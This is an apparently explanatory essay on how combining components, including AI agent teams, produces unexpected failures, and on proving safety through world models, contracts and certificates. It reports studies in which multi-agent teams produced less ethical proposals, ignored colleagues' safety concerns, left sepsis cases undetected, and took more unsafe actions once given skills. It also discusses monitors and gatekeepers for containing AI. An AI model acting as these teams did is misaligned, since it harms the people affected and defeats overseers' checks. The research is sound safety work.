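WPA2 is a case of a missing assumption, as are the DafnyCOMP contracts that left out a guarantee the next function needed. The verifier caught these omissions because the next function's requirement was written down. The transposed key derivation looks like an ordinary mistake that the specification was too weak to catch. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly distinguishes a *requirement gap*, where people leave out something they want, from a *model gap*, where the conditions used to evaluate the software differ from those it will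 meet. It argues that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in a changing world.

The two kinds of gap need different checks. Fuzzing the interface can expose a false assumption about the network, but it won't reveal that a specification is incomplete. To find incomplete specifications, Fonseca and colleagues introduced random errors into the proved code and looked for versions that the verifier still accepted. Rediscovering the gap in IronFleet's specification took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function. Neither check would have helped much with WPA2 if engineers had applied it to the handshake and the encryption separately.

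## Experiments with combined AI models and agents

An AI *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, running commands and using other tools until it finishes a task. Companies increasingly run several agents at once, each with its own part of a job. The formal definition of feature interaction is hard to apply to them because their instructions are in ordinary language and rarely amount to a specification. An agent may also pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so researchers compare success rates instead of checking whether a property holds.

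### Two agents adding two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the telephone problem. It tests pairs of agents that add different features to the same program. The 652 tasks use 12 open-source libraries, and the features are small, changing about 52 lines of code on average. For each group of features, the researchers wrote a version of the program that includes them all and passes every test. Every pair can therefore be combined, although in 77 percent of the tasks the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflict when merged.

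Each task works like this:

1. Each agent gets its own copy of the program and a description of its own feature, but not of the other agent's.
2. The agents work at the same time. They can send each other messages but can't see each other's code.
3. The system merges their changes, using a small model to clear up trivial conflicts.
4. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

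For comparison, a single agent had to add both features.

| Model | One agent, both features (%) | Two agents, one feature each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6 | 5 |

These figures don't show whether each agent could have added its own feature correctly, so some failures may come from agents that couldn't. In a later conference version, Khatua and colleagues looked only at pairs where each agent could solve its own feature. The best models still failed together about half the time. Human pairs solved nine in ten tasks under the same conditions, so splitting the work was not the main obstacle. This is good evidence that combining agents caused failures, although some of the failures might have happened because an agent that solved its feature once didn't solve it the next time.

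The researchers read 50 of the failed runs to learn why they failed. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it had not. For example, one agent told its partner that it was adding a data type for identifiers and warned it not to add the same type. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including that type. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong. In another 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26 percent communication broke down, as when an agent did not answer a question.

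Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly affect success, apparently because agents discussed where to edit more than what the code should do. In one task, two agents were adding options to a function that sorts items into groups. One option controls whether "CA" and "ca" belong to different groups, and it should be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent reported that the option was on by default, neither noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

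On 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. This decline is steeper than would be expected if each extra agent simply added another feature that could fail independently. In that case, the two-agent result would imply about 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four.

### Newer models and a team lead

In May 2026 the project's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5. A single agent completed 56 percent of the tasks and two agents completed 51 percent, a small gap that could be largely due to chance. The newer model may be only part of the reason the gap was small, because these agents could also fetch each other's code through git, a tool for sharing and merging changes.

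In most of the successful pairs, one agent's version must already have contained both features. Of all pairs, 51 percent passed, but only 13 percent produced different changes that merged cleanly. In the other 87 percent, the agents submitted identical code, or their changes conflicted and the test used the first agent's version alone.

A third arrangement deliberately made one agent the lead. The lead added its own feature and then combined it with its partner's, and the two shared a task list and notes. These teams completed 61 percent of the tasks, more than the single agent. In a smaller trial, removing the notes cut successes from 31 out of 50 to 15 out of 46. The teams were slower than a single agent because the lead typically worked for about two minutes after its partner had finished.

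Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) attributes the failures to a lack of social intelligence and predicts that the remedy will be training, not better prompts. That may be right for agents left to organise themselves, but the GPT-5.5 teams improved without new training once one agent was assigned to put the parts together.

### Sorting the failures of agent teams

Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of agent teams in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six annotators examined records of seven popular systems working on more than 200 tasks, and the researchers identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators' agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is high, but the researchers had revised the categories over several rounds to improve agreement. People can apply the categories consistently,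 though the categories could still misidentify the causes.

According to the blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, 44.2 percent of the failures were system design problems and 32.3 percent were misalignment between agents. That leaves 23.5 percent for the third category, failures to check the work properly.

Many of these are probably not composition failures. The design category includes disobeying the task, repeating steps and losing the conversation history, which a single agent can also do. The shares also come from classifying failures, without testing whether each agent could do its own part. The 32.3 percent figure is the closest to a rate of interaction failures, but it is a share of all failures, so it does not show how often teams fail this way.

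*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts a much larger set of 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find all the broader categories, but finding nearly all 26 types took samples of about 2,000. A short catalogue like Bellcore's 22 telephone examples may therefore cover the main kinds of problems but miss rare ones.

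### Safe alone, less safe in a team

Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The agents in the next two studies share a goal, so their failures fit best under miscoordination.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Ten of the 12 jobs were consulting proposals based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One involved a bank that wanted higher profits from its loans. Another language model rated each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, using principles that the model's developer, Anthropic, had published.

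With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also preferred the single agent's, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The records suggest two reasons. First, managers split the job into narrow tasks, and ethical limits that were not written into a task tended to disappear. This resembles the AI-written contracts that left out a guarantee the next function needed. Second, some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing those agents.

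Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", but the result varied by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished on the consulting jobs and a medical task but stayed the same on a news recommender. GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in a team, so its score had little room to fall.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the medical task. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27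 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times. The table shows how much lower the safety score was for a team than for a single agent. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For the news recommender, it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

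| Model | Sepsis (points) | News recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task would have been a poor predictor of its result on the other.

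Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, partly because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to the outcome of each run. The evidence was also weaker for the recommender.

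Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. The lead in the GPT-5.5 teams had a similar role.

Both studies are good controlled comparisons, but they don't quite meet the formal definition of a feature interaction. On the sepsis task, the single agent could not satisfy both requirements either, so the team chose a worse trade-off rather than breaking a specification that had held before. The researchers also compared a team with one agent doing the whole job, and did not check each member's part separately. A coder may have done what its narrow instructions required. If so, the failure would resemble a feature interaction more closely, but checking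 this would require specifications for the subtasks.

### Adding a skill or a connection

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment more like adding a feature to a base system. A *skill* is a reusable set of instructions for a type of task, written by an expert or extracted from an agent's earlier successes. The researchers ran agents with and without harmless skills, keeping the requests, tools and environment the same. Across five language models and three benchmarks, the skills made unsafe actions more common, and improving the skills for ordinary tasks could increase them further. Much of the increase came from steps in the skills that an agent could carry out directly.

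An agent's safety record without a skill is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave with it. It is harder to say whether the skill was correct on its own, because a skill does nothing until an agent uses it. "Harmless" here describes the skill's content or the runs it came from, and may not hold in the situations where an agent later applies the skill.

Connecting agents can also change the outcome without any change to the agents themselves. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. Only some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts led to runaway cascades, in which a song's popularity had less and less to do with its appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to these cascades than people and less able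 to correct them. The feedback resembles that between the two equations that are stable separately but grow without limit when connected. This is evidence of interaction more than of failure, because nobody had specified what a good set of recommendations would be.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that agents that are safe on every possible input when alone can be unsafe together. Suppose one agent only ever sends its partner a certain number, and the partner runs a dangerous program only if another agent sends it that number. Neither can do any harm alone, but together they run the program. The proof doesn't show how often such pairs would arise by accident.

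If the agents have limited memory, running a particular team for long enough can in principle settle whether it is safe. But this runs into the same state explosion as model checking did with telephone features, and a language model's working text can take vastly more forms than a telephone has states.

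## Safety certificates for world models built from parts

Testing agents together can reveal problems but can't rule them out, so some researchers want AI systems to come with proofs of safety. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the world in which the system acts. Any description large enough to be useful will probably have many parts made by different people, and each part may rely on something that another part changes.

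### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those predictions are.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a *safety certificate*, which is a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

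One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification rejects sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier has to show that the risk from a sequence stays below a set bound. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system came up with the sequence, because only the sequence has to pass the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that is learned from data and that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Close to the top is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. One system can combine models from different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of society. To avoid having to predict what people will do, they suggest listing everything a person might do and making the verifier check each possibility.

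They want models made of parts partly because a model grounded in physics would take an immense amount of computing to build and verify. They would instead combine approximate models as modules, much as scientists describe a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. An engineer could also split the proof about a whole system into smaller proofs about its components. Splitting the proof is difficult when a component has no specification (it is hard to define formally what counts as recognising a pedestrian), so they cite methods that infer contracts between components automatically.

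Cost is another reason. A company has to pay for thorough tests of each new AI system, but good specifications and verification methods could be reused for many systems. A certified model of a heating system, for example, should also be reusable, as long as its certificate still holds in the next building. The telephone companies' experience suggests that this condition is hard to meet, though that is an inference from a different technology.

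### ARIA's programme

Dalrymple launched a programme to build such tools at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has £59 million in funding and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had cancelled a strand on training specialised AI models because it expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the necessary skills soon anyway. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million saved into tools and judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less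 likely than before.

Several of the planned tools are directly relevant to feature interaction. One is a language for world models with composition operators and "a library of composability results", which would presumably help engineers determine when they can combine certified models. Another is a database that stores certificates beside the models they certify. When two people's changes conflict, it is supposed to identify the constraint that the combination violates. Ammann also wants interfaces that help people find hidden assumptions. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the theory teams, some of which have finished. The teams still active in September 2026 included one on the mathematics of connecting systems and one on certificates for systems with random behaviour.

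The applications have moved to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Projects run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep adjusting their ambitions, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA article about the call for proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further proposal deadline of 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds software.

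ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Software is a sensible place to start because its interfaces are explicit and the need is urgent. But success with software would be weaker evidence about models of buildings or power grids, where parts also affect each other through heat and air.

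### A room that gets too cold

For example, a meeting room in winter must stay at 18°C or above, and the outside temperature never falls below 0°C. (The numbers here and in the rest of this section are illustrative.)

One engineer models the heat. The walls lose 80 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside. The ventilation brings in a constant 0.1 cubic metres of fresh air per second, and warming it takes another 120 watts per degree. The heater provides up to 4,000 watts, and the thermostat turns it fully on before the room cools to 18°C. At full power the room would settle at 4,000 ÷ 200 = 20°C, so the engineer certifies that the room never falls below 18°C. The model leaves out body heat, which could only warm the room.

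Another engineer models the carbon dioxide. Each person needs about 0.0083 cubic metres of fresh air per second to keep the level at or below 1,000 parts per million. The fan adjusts the airflow to the number of people, up to 36, who need 0.3 cubic metres per second. The engineer certifies that the carbon dioxide limit always holds.

When 36 people come in, the fan triples the airflow, and the room loses 440 watts per degree instead of 200. The heater alone could keep it at only about 9°C. Body heat, at 100 watts per person, adds 3,600 watts, so the room settles at 7,600 ÷ 440 = 17.3°C, which breaks the temperature limit. This happens even though both models are accurate and both certificates are correct for the conditions their engineers assumed.

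The heat engineer relied on constant airflow and didn't record it. Written out as contracts, the two models look like this:

| Model | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Outside air at 0°C or above; airflow of exactly 0.1 m³/s | Room at 18°C or above |
| Ventilation | At most 36 people; normal outdoor air | Carbon dioxide at or below 1,000 ppm; airflow between 0 and 0.3 m³/s |

An airflow between 0 and 0.3 is not always 0.1, so a program that compares the contracts will reject the combination. It can do this only if the heat engineer has listed the airflow.

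The heat engineer then needs a new proof that covers a range of airflows. Call the airflow q. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1,200 joules, so at 18°C the room loses 18 × (80 + 1,200q) watts. The heater is fully on by then, and the room can't get any colder if

4,000 ≥ 18 × (80 + 1,200q)

which holds when q is at most about 0.118. The contract can now assume "at most 0.118" in place of "exactly 0.1", but that is enough fresh air for only 14 people. If the fan obeyed this limit with 36 people in the room, the carbon dioxide would rise to about 1,900 parts per million. For 36 people no proof will help, and somebody has to buy a bigger heater or recover heat from the outgoing air.

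A more detailed contract would allow the same equipment to keep more people warm. Suppose the ventilation engineer also guarantees that the fan supplies just 0.0083 cubic metres of air per second for each person present. The heat engineer can then count body heat. At 18°C, heating each person's fresh air takes 180 watts and each person's body provides 100, a net loss of 80 watts. The walls lose 1,440 watts, which leaves 2,560 for the people, enough for 32. The simpler contract is safe but *conservative*. It excludes 18 people whom the room could keep warm, because it doesn't account for high airflow and body heat occurring together.

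### Four ways to connect two models

The ARIA-funded paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general rule for combining certificates. The engineer must prove that, given how the parts are connected, their guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole. The engineer must also prove that those guarantees, plus whatever the whole assumes about the outside world, imply every assumption that a part makes. How hard this is depends on how the parts affect each other.

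If two models share no variables, combining their certificates takes little extra work. The engineer only has to check that the two guarantees together imply the property wanted of the whole system. Most of the work is confirming that the models share nothing. Comparing lists of variable names isn't enough, because the smart home studies found many effects that pass through air, heat or movement and never appear in an app's code.

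The meeting room is a case of one-way influence, since the ventilation affects the temperature but not the reverse. The ventilation engineer has to guarantee everything the heat model assumes about airflow, over its whole range. The proofs can then be done in order, starting with ventilation.

Suppose a new rule slows the fan whenever the room is colder than 19°C. This creates feedback, so each certificate depends on the other. As with the earlier circular proofs, step-by-step induction can prove that fixed limits hold, such as 18°C, but it can't prove stability.

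Capucci and Myers handle the stability case with *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function gives each state a value, rather like stored energy, that is zero at the resting point and falls steadily when nothing disturbs the system. Connecting the parts uses up some of this decay, and the amount used is the *slack*. Slack adds up with each connection, and the proof needs some decay to be left at the end. In the earlier pair of equations with a coefficient of 0.8, the connection uses 0.8 of a decay rate of 1, which leaves 0.2. With a coefficient of 1.2, no decay is left and the proof fails. Their paper is pure theory, and they leave practical tools to future work.

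Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, also find feedback harder to handle than one-way chains. They point out that designing contracts for circular reasoning is much harder than using contracts already supplied. Their method designs such contracts for networks of linear systems whose parts affect each other only weakly.

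Two parts can also compete for a shared resource without sending each other anything. Suppose the heater draws 4,000 watts at full power and the fan draws 1,500, on a circuit that can carry 5,000. Each certificate assumes its part can get the power it needs, but if both run at full power, the circuit breaker trips. The engineer has to divide the supply into shares that total at most 5,000 watts, then prove each certificate again using its part's share. If the heater gets 3,500 watts, the cautious version of the heat proof allows 11 people instead of 14.

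In telephony, call waiting and three-way calling clashed because both needed the same bridge. People who build world models will probably also forget to list shared resources, because a part that runs alone always gets what it needs. This is an inference from telephony, and nobody appears to have tested it on world models.

### Adding up the failure bounds

Certificates for uncertain systems usually bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. Such a certificate amounts to a *probabilistic contract*: if the assumptions hold, the guarantee fails with at most a small stated probability.

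Suppose three parts each have a certificate that bounds the probability of failure in a year at 0.0001. If all the assumptions hold, the whole can fail only if at least one part does, so the probability is at most

0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0003

This is true even if the failures tend to happen together. Now suppose there is a probability of 0.01 that one of the assumptions is false. In the worst case, a false assumption always leads to failure, and the bound becomes

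0.01 + 0.0003 = 0.0103

About 97 percent of this total comes from the chance that the assumption is false. Making all three certificates ten times better would lower the total only to 0.01003, whereas halving the chance of a false assumption would lower it to 0.0053. If a false assumption caused harm only one time in ten, the total would be 0.0013, but somebody would have to justify the one-in-ten figure.

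In the meeting room, the assumption fails whenever more than 14 people come in, and the building's manager could estimate how often that happens. But no one can estimate how likely an unnoticed assumption is to fail. The calculated total omits that probability, so the certificate will understate the risk.

The bounds also have to cover the same period. A bound of 0.0001 per hour adds up to 0.876 over the 8,760 hours in a year, far more than a bound of 0.0001 per year. Bounds add up across parts in the same way. With 1,000 parts at 0.0001 each, the bound for the whole is 0.1, and with 10,000 parts it is 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

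Redundant parts can lower the combined failure rate, but only if they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two independent backups with a failure rate of 1/n each have a combined rate of 1/n², which would turn 0.0001 into 0.00000001. Multiplying the rates would have badly understated the risk for Ariane 5's two guidance units, because they ran the same software.

The same paper gives a formula that accounts for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, this gives about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. The formula holds only if the bound ε applies at each step regardless of what happened before. Otherwise, the engineer can only add up the error probabilities, which reduces the guarantee for 1,000 steps to zero.

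### Certificates from control theory

Control engineers already have ways to build a certificate for a network from certificates for its parts. Many of these methods use *barrier functions*, which give each state a number that is low where the system starts and high in every unsafe state. If the number can't climb from the low values to the high ones, the system stays safe. The new proof for the meeting room is a simple argument of this kind, since it shows that the temperature cannot cross 18°C.

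For systems with random disturbances, the engineer proves that the number rises only slowly on average. Suppose it is never negative, starts at 1 or less, is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most 0.01 per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most (1 + 0.01n) ÷ 1,000. That bound is 0.002 for 100 steps and about 0.1 for 10,000, so the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs.

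Finding one barrier function for a large system is difficult. Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates*, avoid this by working on one part at a time:

1. They break a complicated requirement into simpler tasks about which states the system may reach.
2. For each part, a program looks for a smaller certificate and a controller that goes with it. In one version, it proposes a certificate, searches for a state where the certificate fails, and tries again.
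3. They check a small-gain condition on the connections, which requires disturbances to shrink as they travel around every loop.
4. If the condition holds, the smaller certificates combine into one for the network, with a lower bound on the probability that the network meets the requirement.

*Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (2020) extends the approach to parts that jump between modes, such as a heater with a few fixed settings. Its proofs include conditions on how long a part stays in one mode. The certificates cover a limited period.

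Working on one part at a time makes the method conservative. A small-gain condition rejects some safe networks, as it did the earlier pair of equations with opposite signs. If the search finds no certificate, the engineer doesn't learn whether the system is dangerous or the method is too conservative. Rejecting a safe system is a better mistake than certifying a dangerous one, but a company that can't certify a safe design may be tempted to drop the requirement.

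### Whether the world can be modelled

All these methods start from equations that somebody has already written, and critics doubt that anyone can write adequate ones for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols, so at best it can guarantee how a rough approximation of the world will behave. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool gave no guarantee about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

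Biology is harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The modeller would also need initial measurements, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise compares the biology needed for such proofs to "a thousand years of progress".

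One reply is that the proposals are narrower than this. A commenter on Dickson's article points out that a DNA machine could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens without simulating anybody's body. But with a simpler model, the guarantee is also narrower, because a machine that checks a list doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both this version and a broader one, in which the verifier bounds the risk from any sequence. Dickson's objection is much stronger against the broader version.

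Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify and don't have to verify existing ones. Omohundro's main concern is infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak keys, where designers control much of what the model has to describe.

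Another commenter accepts that engineers may one day prove nearly everything about how their own program behaves, but asks how they could prove that it never harms anything else. A series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. The proof would have to cover every system the program might reach, and nobody has a model of them all. This is a feature interaction problem in which the model leaves out one of the interacting components.

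The commenters also disagree about physics. Omohundro argues that the basic laws are known for everything in ordinary life, and that each engineering field has formal models grounded in them. A critic replies that each field has its own approximations, and that people who work on optical fibres, friction and fluids often rely on measurements because they can't derive their models from anything deeper. If so, assumptions are most likely to clash where models from different fields are joined. In the meeting room, a small example of this, assumptions clashed even though both engineers had the physics right.

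Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the general objection. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, every other approach to safety also relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The third answer is less convincing, because an AI system might have such a model in a form that nobody can inspect. It might also need to predict only the parts of the world that its plan uses, while a safety proof has to cover everything relevant to harm.

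Their practical answer is to monitor the system while it runs. If the monitor detects something the world model doesn't allow, a simpler backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup is needed because switching off isn't always safe, for example when a self-driving car is on a motorway. Engineers can also certify a system for a short period and require a new certificate before it continues.

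In the meeting room, a monitor would raise an alarm when the airflow passed 0.118. If the room starts at 20°C and warming it by one degree takes 2 million joules, the room would take about 100 minutes to cool to 18°C with 36 people inside, which is plenty of time to ask some of them to leave. Monitoring works well here because a sensor can measure the airflow and the harm comes slowly. It would do little against a pathogen that somebody has already released. The backup is also one more component that can interact with the others, as TCAS did with the air traffic controller over Überlingen.

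### What better provers leave undone

In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, while Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help verification in time. The optimists were right about theorem proving, since AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Finding a certificate may therefore soon be the easy part, especially since a small, trusted program can check it regardless of how the AI found it.

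But the proof for the meeting room was one line of arithmetic that any engineer could have done. The engineers didn't know that the airflow would change. A better prover could have certified the original heat model faster, but the certificate would have been just as wrong about the room. On a larger scale, Ammann similarly expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to understand and check.

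Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces limits that no engineering can remove. One argument is that even simple versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case. This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because programs often solve large NP-complete problems in practice, and designers can avoid the difficult ones.

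AI may also help find hidden assumptions, which is one of the uses Ammann lists. A model could check whether the airflow is really constant, but it would need access to both engineers' documents. Ammann notes that certified parts will have to pass between organisations, some of which will want to keep their designs private, and suggests cryptographic methods that let a buyer check a proof without seeing everything behind it. Such a method could show that the heat certificate is valid, but the buyer would still need to know that it assumes an airflow of 0.1. Rival telephone companies kept even their feature specifications private, and companies that sell world models may do the same, though this too is an inference from telephony.
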